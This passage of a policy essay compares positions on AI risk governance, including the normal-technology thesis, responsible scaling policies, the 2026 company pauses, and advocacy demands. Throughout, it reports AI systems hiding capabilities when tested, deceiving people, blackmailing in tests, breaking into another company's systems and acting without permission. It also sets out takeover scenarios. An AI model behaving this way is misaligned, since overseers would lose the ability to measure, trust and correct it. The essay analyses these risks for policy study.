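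"AI as Normal Technology" proposes two tests for policy instead of relying on probabilities. A policy should help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind it prove wrong, and a state should not limit people's freedom for reasons that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor say that, in their experience, many of the scholars and advocates who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 did so because they thought the government was overstepping its authority. The tests favour most of the paper's proposals, but the fourth group of resilience measures fails the first test, because releasing powerful models openly could do enormous harm if superintelligence is possible and hard to control. Someone who recommends open release anyway, even cautiously, has judged that danger to be fairly unlikely without putting a number on it.

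### Derek Thompson and "extraordinary" intervention

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the American journalist Thompson (2026) finds that the economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. American growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and even radiologists, whose work looked easy to automate, had more jobs and higher pay. Thompson is less reassured about safety, arguing that AI models develop dangerous abilities their developers don't foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

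Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", so they did. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government, such as through an emergency order. Each of these features calls for a stronger justification. By this standard, a duty to report incidents is hardly extraordinary, but MIRI's treaty is highly extraordinary even if every legislature ratifies it, because it restricts developers and chip owners who have harmed nobody.

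The reply also separates two arguments that readers of the 2025 essay had tended to merge. Firms have to reorganize to profit from AI, but criminals can use it to attack them without doing so, which means slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse relies instead on the balance between attack and defence. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided experts for years and are free to download. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they have fuller access to their own systems. Even so, worms did billions of dollars of damage during the transition, and 15-year-olds took down large websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to bring another rough period for schools, hospitals and power grids, and want governments to pay for the testing and repairs that these institutions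 can't afford.

For biological weapons, "AI as Normal Technology" proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. This part of the case is weaker because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute, while a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight. Defence against an engineered disease therefore depends far more on stopping the attacker from making it.

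"AI as Normal Technology" openly discusses the political difficulty of resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the American federal government is poor at all three. Restricting a handful of AI companies by executive order is much easier. The resilience programme therefore depends on a government that works better than the present one, as does MIRI's treaty.

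### How much time does restriction buy?

Much of the dispute depends on the open-weight lag, the time it takes for models that anyone can download to match the best closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan say that open models, together with paid access to closed ones, leave the public "at most a few months" behind the frontier. If so, they argue, restriction can only delay attackers from getting a new capability. MIRI draws the opposite conclusion about policy but made a fairly similar estimate of how quickly others follow, putting the nearest Chinese company about six months behind the leading American ones.

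A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders move fast enough. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and an open model will match it in six months. If hospitals get early access to the new model, those that can repair their systems in four months will finish in time, but those that depend on old equipment and need two years will be exposed for 18 months. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that a delay can help, since they think pre-release testing could give defenders time to prepare.

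The present lag is also a poor guide to what a strict policy could achieve, because companies are now allowed to publish powerful models and sell access to them. Suppose instead that governments controlled chips so tightly that an outside group could use only a hundredth of the computation that went into the best restricted model. As in the earlier example of MIRI's compute cap, better methods would close that gap in roughly one to four years. A strict policy might therefore delay outside groups by years, as long as nobody stole or published the model. But it would require licences, limits on open models and constant monitoring, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments would have to tighten these controls as training became cheaper.

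### The AI Futures Project's objections

The most detailed criticism is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. It expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, to begin within 2 to 10 years.

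The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that advanced AI will spread slowly. The AI Futures Project replies that the speed depends on the boldest users. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to approve it. The project's scenario also needs only AI companies, governments and armies to adopt AI early. The essay notes that most people used AI for only a small share of their working hours, but it leaves military AI out of its analysis, so it doesn't fully answer the point about armies.

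*The outside world limits how fast AI can improve.* Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. But teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and the AI Futures Project concludes that the limit is how much a system learns from each example, which better AI could improve. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answer that a better design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system. A drug trial, for example, takes time however clever its designer is. They therefore hold that their framework would remain valid even if AI could improve itself. Narayanan (2026) is more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he says the framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would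 suddenly put everyone out of work.

One objection to superintelligence is that the idea is confused or impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor say that intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale. In response, the AI Futures Project cites a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a person, since size could mean height, weight or volume, even though a jumbo jet is clearly larger. The group also sees no reason why the limits of forecasting or persuasion should lie at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never treated human ability as fixed by biology. They argue that people become more capable as their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools, so AI alone should be compared with people using AI. Yet they concede that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, so the strength of their reply depends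 on how many other tasks are like chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor maintain in their guide that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is near human level, because it gives people more time. Beyond that level, the group compares controlling AI to facing a hostile intelligence service. Good passwords stop ordinary thieves, but an agency facing enemy spies also has to know whether its own staff are loyal. The group adds that AI can't defend people against misaligned AI if the defending systems are misaligned too. This is the widest disagreement between the two sides, and it depends on whether AI will become much more capable than the people and programs supervising it.

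Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the danger to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the earth, and later measurements ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, because no measurement would settle whether it will happen. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. It also points out that in early March 2020, some commentators thought a global COVID-19 pandemic was too uncertain to worry about. Research may well reduce the uncertainty about misalignment, but governments have to decide what to do before the results come in.

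Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments needn't prepare for what lies beyond the next stage of AI, just as people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have planned for electricity. The AI Futures Project answers that a crisis 50 years away would still affect our children, and that people now wish earlier generations had used antibiotics more sparingly. Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer each objection because they felt the two sides were talking past each other, but they say that detailed scenarios of the far future make sense only to people who already hold the other worldview.

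The AI Futures Project nevertheless calls them perhaps "75% allies". Both sides want transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. The group also says it does not want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, because it expects those companies to reach a dangerous level of capability first.

### The accelerationist case

Because Narayanan and Kapoor support open models and oppose licensing, they can sound like accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible and see most regulation as an obstacle. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) treats the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) as representative of accelerationism. Andreessen believes that everything good follows from growth, and that only technology can sustain growth without limit. He thinks markets discover uses for technology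 that no planner would have thought of. He expects the gains to reach people far beyond the inventors, and he fears a future of stagnation.

There is a serious argument against restricting AI early. People blame a regulator for approving a dangerous product, but hardly ever for keeping a useful one off the market. If AI would speed up the search for medicines, people would die because of a five-year delay, even though nobody could name them. Early rules also tend to favor companies big enough to employ lawyers, and a country that slows down may come to depend on one that did not. The argument is strongest where people can correct their mistakes, and it has little force for someone who expects a mistake that nobody survives.

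Narayanan and Kapoor share some of these worries. A rule that treats all of insurance as high-risk, for example, may burden a program that only reads scanned forms. But they don't trust markets to make AI safe. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the consequences, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect some AI companies to do the same. They also take their opponents' fears more seriously than Andreessen does. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, he often dismisses critics of technology as "Luddites" or "communists". In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid concern and said he was glad people were researching them.

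## If-then commitments and responsible scaling policies

People who disagree about whether AI will ever become dangerous can sometimes agree on what a developer should do if it does. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply a stated safeguard, or stop, if a model turns out to have a stated capability. Anthropic published the first set of these commitments in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organization GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

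### How an if-then commitment works

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) explains these commitments with an example about weapons. He worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

In the example, a model crosses the capability threshold if it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights securely enough that terrorists would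 be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both should not release or even keep the model, and will probably have to pause development when tests show that the threshold is near.

Nobody can run the most direct test, which would be to give novices the model and see whether they produce a weapon. Researchers could have novices carry out similar laboratory steps with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most testers therefore set an easier task, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails the easy task almost certainly can't do the hard one, so these tests are good at clearing weak models. They become less informative as models improve, because a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards are required when a model seems close to the threshold.

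He thinks the form is an appealing compromise. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year expects strict safeguards next year, while someone who expects it never sees little cost beyond the testing. But agreeing on the form still requires people to share several assumptions about how a catastrophe would happen:

- The danger appears as a capability that someone can measure in a model.
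- Tests find the capability before it does harm.
- Models do not hide it.
- Safeguards can be ready in time.
- One developer's restraint matters even if its rivals continue.

MIRI doubts that tests or safeguards would work on a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would question whether testing a model can show how dangerous it is, because they think the danger depends mostly on what people connect the model to and how they use it.

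### Which dangers the companies track

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds.

| Danger | What crosses the threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filter requests and answers, control access, protect the weights |
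| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team can use a model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on systems that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later catastrophe likelier | Publish its assessment of the systems, its monitoring and the remaining risk |
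| Automated research | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or automation doubles the rate of AI progress | Log and analyze all critical development work, strengthen security, and get an outside review |

Karnofsky describes the other two companies' frameworks as they stood in 2024. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if the rating was high or lower. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels", including one for weapons, but would choose the safeguards case by case. Its rule for stopping was less definite than OpenAI's, because if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further work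 or add other protections.

Karnofsky also found references across the industry to cyberattacks, persuasion and the ability to complete high-stakes tasks autonomously. Companies disagree about which of these need their own threshold. Anthropic's current list has no threshold for cyberattacks, though OpenAI gave a model its highest rating for that danger in 2026.

### Could a threshold register gradual disempowerment?

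None of these thresholds measures how much influence people have lost. Karnofsky acknowledges that if-then commitments suit a few discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up over many small incidents. For risks that build up this way, he thinks it may be best to watch for trouble and react.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems comes closest to addressing Kulveit and colleagues' worry that institutions will stop needing people, because it depends partly on how much people rely on AI. A ministry that handed most of its work to AI systems might cross the threshold. But the recommended safeguard is a strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage. A developer could make that argument about perfectly obedient systems, and the ministry would still no longer need its officials.

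Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether AI could replace all of its technical staff at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Anthropic's reason for using this test is that faster AI research could bring on the other dangers very quickly. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment would also want to know whether AI could replace judges, journalists and soldiers, which the threshold doesn't cover.

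A government could write an if-then commitment for gradual disempowerment, such as a promise to limit automation in the civil service if less than half of government revenue came from taxes on people's wages and purchases. This rule would require measurements of a country instead of a model, and it would have to bind the state, since no AI developer could restore the influence people had lost. Testing a model before release could show at most that replacing people had become possible. It couldn't substitute for measuring the country, because the same model might do little harm in one country and displace most officials in another.

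### How large a margin a threshold needs

Even when a test can measure a danger, the developer has to act before the model reaches the dangerous level. How early depends on how fast models improve and how much time passes between tests.

One measure of AI progress is the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. If this length doubles every four months and a developer tests every six, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks. A model that can complete 15-hour tasks today could complete 42-hour tasks by the next test, so the developer would have to act on any result above about 14 hours.

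This margin is enough only if the developer stops improving the model as soon as it gets such a result. If it continues while it spends three months preparing safeguards, the margin must cover nine months of growth and rises to 4.8, so the developer would have to act at about 8.4 hours. A company that won't promise to stop therefore needs a much earlier trigger to get the same protection.

| Doubling time of task length | Growth over 3 months | Growth over 6 months | Growth over 9 months |
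|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.4x |
| 4 months | 1.7x | 2.8x | 4.8x |
| 2 months | 2.8x | 8x | 23x |

The margin must also allow for errors in testing. If testers haven't found the best way to prompt a model, and so measure only half the task length it can handle, the margin has to rise from 2.8 to 5.7.

A margin can also become too small without anyone changing it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If the faster pace cut the doubling time from four months to two, a margin of 2.8 would last three months instead of six.

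Anthropic's first policy set a fixed margin of 6x in "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better methods), so it can't be compared directly with the figures in the table. In October 2024 the company dropped this margin, saying that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number. The same revision lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests. Both changes had sensible reasons, but a longer interval calls for a larger margin, and Anthropic lengthened the interval while giving up its fixed margin.

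Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a general Risk Report every three to six months. It also analyzes the risks of any significantly more capable model that it releases in between, and of certain internal models within 30 days of deciding that they pose significantly greater risks. These additional analyses shorten the interval between assessments when progress is fast, provided that someone notices the jump. The schedule does not help if a capability appears all at once. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its analysis.

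### Whether tests find what a model can do

Testers can miss a capability even when the model does not hide it. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance, such as having the model reason step by step. Another round of tests was three days late. Anthropic (2026) judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the models of 2024.

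The tests have since become harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk to avoid relying on that judgment alone.

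A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but acknowledges that this may be wrong and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. A low score is good evidence of low ability as long as models are poor at deception, but once they are good at it, a dangerous model could hide its abilities and score as low as a harmless one. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers who reach the automated-research threshold treat much of their own evidence as suspect, because AI systems may have helped produce it.

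Whether a test result crosses a threshold can also depend on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic revised the definition of its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026. The current version requires AI progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. If AI's help only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the threshold is not crossed. METR's estimate of a doubling looks close to this, but it concerns well-specified tasks and compares Anthropic with itself a year earlier. Careful people could disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, and Anthropic says the concept has "proven difficult to operationalize".

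*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes such commitments more sharply by considering what people would have written in 2020. They might well have promised to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued.

A defender can reply that people in 2020 would have been guessing at which signs matter. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, required stricter safeguards for models able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. In 2024 the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify those safeguards, and began treating it as a reason for further testing. That may have been the right decision, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company moved a threshold because it learned something or because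 a model was about to cross it.

### Whether the safeguards are in place

Karnofsky expects the commitments to give companies a deadline. If a company thinks its models will reach a threshold in two years, it knows when the safeguards have to be ready and can hire people to build them. Anthropic has said that several of its safety and security teams greatly increased their hiring for this reason. It also set a goal of becoming as good at finding ways around its own weapons filters as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. It reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

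A company can also have a safeguard and fail to use it. The August Risk Report disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so this is weak evidence about the protection of released models. It is better evidence that outsiders can't tell from reading a company's commitments whether the company is keeping them. They found out about this lapse because Anthropic's current policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described.

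### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this commitment with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second contains what it thinks every leading developer should do to keep the risk low, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow this list if other developers don't.

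Its reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the best models. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. A six-week pause would delay a dangerous capability by six weeks, but a year-long pause would delay it by only three months, because the rival would have developed it by then.

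Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. Both require that it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, and its own safeguards are worse. The promise does not cover a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards, which is the most likely case if Dario Amodei is right that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

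Karnofsky's 2024 paper already allowed for an escape clause, under which a company could abandon its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. The third version of Anthropic's policy reverses the burden of proof. An escape clause requires the company to stop unless it can point to a careless rival, while the new policy requires it to stop only if it can show that no rival is close or that all of them are careful. Neither is easy to show, because companies keep much of their work secret.

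In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by the person who led the rewrite, defends the change, saying that some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. The post concedes that the old policy was easy to read as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

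GovAI gives the change qualified support because it considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't keep. It adds that the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. Other companies copied the first version, and they might copy the retreat too. Critics also rightly point out, and GovAI doesn't answer, that a company's promise to stop even if its rivals continue can persuade those rivals and governments that the danger is serious, even if a pause would delay the technology only briefly. A promise that depends on what rivals do is less persuasive, though it may be easier to keep.

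### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case of a company acting on a threshold. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On September 1, it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

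The threshold led to tighter controls and restricted access, but it did not keep the model off the market. The 2024 wording of OpenAI's framework could have allowed this, because the company rated models after applying safeguards. A model able to carry out critical attacks could still receive a lower rating if users couldn't access that ability. Compliance would then have depended almost entirely on whether the safeguards held. OpenAI has since revised the framework, so the 2024 wording isn't enough to determine whether the release complied with its rules.

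OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, for safety and security work. On September 28 it halted the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. If-then commitments usually rely on thresholds for what a model can do, so they fit this case poorly, since the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it acted without permission. Capability affects how much damage such behavior would do, but a more capable model that stayed within its instructions might be safe to release.

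On November 30, Anthropic announced its own delay, moving the start of its next model's initial training from November to January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if safety progress by then was unsatisfactory, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help research its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait addresses a gap in any policy that tests models only before release, because a model could speed up or sabotage AI research while it is still inside the company.

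Defenders of the third version can point out that Anthropic paused without a rule that forced it to, and that the policy had stated since April that the company was free to. Critics can answer that a voluntary pause gives outsiders little to hold the company to, because they can't predict when it will pause and have no agreed test for whether it has resumed too early. Amodei also continues to call a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". At a doubling time of four months, a six-week delay amounts to about a third of one doubling, so its value depends mostly on what Anthropic's staff accomplish during it.

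It is hard to judge how much restraint hurts a company. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic went public less than two weeks before announcing its six-week delay, and its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, although a share price can move for many reasons on a single day.

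On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share. Before crossing each one, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, this would mainly mean showing that it can reliably monitor what its model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. If rivals accepted the proposal, a careful company would no longer have to choose between stopping alone and continuing.

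OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8 on that text, and a better model scores lower. Developers can measure perplexity easily and often, without first deciding which dangerous skill to look for. But they can't tell from a perplexity score whether a model can design a weapon or break into a bank. Companies would also have to measure perplexity on the same text, in the same units, and make sure no model had trained on that text.

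The proposal also limits how far AI may surpass people, though the limit could rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI argues that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it went far beyond human understanding. This brings the company closer to Kulveit and colleagues, who also think that alignment alone is not enough. But OpenAI would limit how intelligent a system may be, not how many human roles it may fill, so companies and ministries could still replace most of their staff with models below the limit.

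## What advocacy organizations ask for and what they expect

Companies write their own if-then commitments and can rewrite them, so many advocacy organizations want governments to set the limits instead. Some want to ban superintelligence, while others mainly want companies to publish their safety practices and report accidents. Their expectations about AI only partly explain this difference.

### PauseAI and ControlAI

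PauseAI, an international protest movement, wants "a temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". Its February 2025 proposal would keep the pause in place until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2025). The pause could become permanent, because PauseAI adds that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train these systems.

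PauseAI warns of a sudden takeover, much like the one in the paperclip maximizer story. Its article *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* says that an AI might behave well until it was certain it could get rid of the people able to switch it off, and that a single rogue system would be enough to cause catastrophe even if nearly all others behaved. PauseAI gives this as its reason for the pause. It also fears that an obedient superintelligence would give its operator unimaginable power, which explains why it asks for democratic control as well as safety.

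PauseAI would allow a new general model only if its safety could be guaranteed. The rule covers any model with more than 10^12 parameters (the weights that training adjusts), more than 10^25 FLOP of training, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The computation limit is ten times MIRI's. Algorithmic progress weakens a computation limit, because developers can train equally capable models with less computation, but it doesn't weaken a limit on test scores. However, someone has to predict the score before training starts, and a developer could train a model to do badly on one known test.

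An international agency would also approve training runs above a certain size, and PauseAI suggests 1 billion parameters as an example. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size would take 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP (6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10), about one-eightieth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty starts to require monitoring. A model that small is unlikely to be capable of a takeover, so the example makes sense only as a very wide safety margin or as a number that nobody has updated.

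Expectations about how much time is left also changed the kind of treaty PauseAI wants. PauseAI (2024) asked for a summit and a treaty that every UN member would sign. Four months later, it said the world might not have the years that ordinary treaties take, and called for a new process that no single country could veto. It also described the involvement of the United States and China as crucial, though no procedure can stop either country from staying out.

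ControlAI, a nonprofit that began its campaign with British lawmakers, says that "we must prohibit the development of superintelligent AI" as a first step. Its *What is AI Extinction Risk?* starts from the premise that nobody can control such a system, so whoever wins the race "simply hands control to the AI itself". Anyone who accepts this would reject Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and impose safety rules afterwards.

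ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for laws that would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit dangerous abilities such as automated AI research and hacking, and require licences for advanced AI development. A ban on deliberate development would not cover a company that reached superintelligence without meaning to. The ban on automated AI research would help close that gap, because many people expect such research to come shortly before superintelligence.

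ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. Countries first adopt rules that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They then create international institutions strong enough to keep those rules in force despite rivalry between states. In the last phase, scientists work out how to measure intelligence and engineer powerful AI that people can control. Twenty years is a long time for any rule based on computation, because if the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall about 3.5 billion-fold over that period.

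### The Future of Life Institute

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short public letter that calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". By mid-2026 the letter had more than 71,000 signatures.

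Its introduction names several dangers: people becoming economically obsolete, disempowerment, lost freedoms, threats to national security, and extinction. A signatory need not believe in all of them. The two conditions also address different fears. Scientific consensus about control would reassure someone who expects a takeover, but it would do little for someone who expects an obedient machine to take their job. That person has more reason to care about public consent.

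Supporters of the letter disagree about whether it proposes a ban. In Hardin's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, says experts want to ban superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the letter, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and would simply require adequate safety measures. Both readings are consistent with the letter because it sets no threshold and doesn't specify who would enforce the proposal.

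FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, is more specific in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he revised in March 2025. He wants global limits on the computation used to train and run AI. He thinks China and the United States must each first decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. An agreement with inspections would then assure each country that the other was not cheating. In the earlier two-country example, this sequence works when the chance of losing control is above about 9.1%, because each country then prefers a mutual halt to racing alone.

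Aguirre would keep what he calls "Tool AI", which people can control, as opposed to AI that becomes an uncontrollable "rival or replacement" for people. He gives three examples of systems that pose few problems: a bot that bids in auctions, which acts by itself but can do little else; a small language model, which is general but weak; and AlphaGo, which excels only at the board game Go. His limits fit the fear of a rival better than the fear of a replacement, because a thousand narrow programs could still replace a great many workers.

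### The Center for AI Safety and Encode

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organized a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Risk* gives separate remedies for each danger, which makes the premises behind its proposals explicit. To deal with races between companies and countries, it recommends "safety regulations, international coordination, and public control of general-purpose AIs". To prevent accidents inside AI companies, it recommends audits, several layers of defence and better information security. It also warns of rogue AI.

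Encode, an American advocacy group that Sneha Revanur founded at 15, worked to pass California's and New York's laws on frontier AI. It praised a similar Illinois law, which also requires outside audits. Encode opposes attempts in Congress to block state AI laws, and its co-director Adam Billen argues that blocking them would leave children, families and workers more vulnerable.

Like any duty to report incidents, Encode's demand for transparency assumes that people would survive some serious failures. This assumption is implicit because the demand doesn't depend on one particular catastrophe. A speaker quoted on Encode's website worries that without regulation there will be an accident like Chernobyl or Three Mile Island, after which the public would tolerate far less risk. That expectation is consistent with the assumption, because people would have to survive the accident to demand stricter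 rules.

In the table, the first two entries for CAIS and Encode are inferences from the remedies they support.

| Organization | Point of no return | Warning | Target | Accepted cost | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | The creation of a superintelligence, at an unknown date | Perhaps none, because the system may hide its aims | Anyone training a general model above about GPT-4's level | A pause that might never end | Stated |
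| ControlAI | The creation of a superintelligence, possibly within a few years | Models already lie and blackmail in tests | Superintelligence projects, automated AI research and hacking | 20 years without superintelligence | Stated |
| Future of Life Institute | Not specified in the letter | Not specified in the letter | Developers of superintelligence | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Stated, for several dangers |
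| Center for AI Safety | Different for each danger | Audits can reveal some weaknesses in time | AI companies, and governments that race each other | Regulation, audits and public control | Stated |
| Encode | Later than at least some serious incidents | Incidents that people survive and report | Large AI companies | Disclosure, audits and fines | Implied |

### Why groups with the same fear make different demands

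Agreement that AI could kill everyone does not seem to settle most policy questions. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run three leading AI companies, all signed the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement on extinction risk. PauseAI and ControlAI quote it to support a pause or a ban. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, prefers the deterrence he proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* to a voluntary moratorium.

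Some of these groups disagree about whether anyone can learn to control a superintelligence by approaching it slowly. The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to improve itself rapidly, recommends a "verified slowdown". Axios' *First look* (2026) describes this as a plan in which companies in several countries would keep moving towards superintelligence, but slowly, and outsiders could check nearly everything except the model weights. ControlAI thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, so a slower race would only postpone the disaster unless it left time to develop a new science of control.

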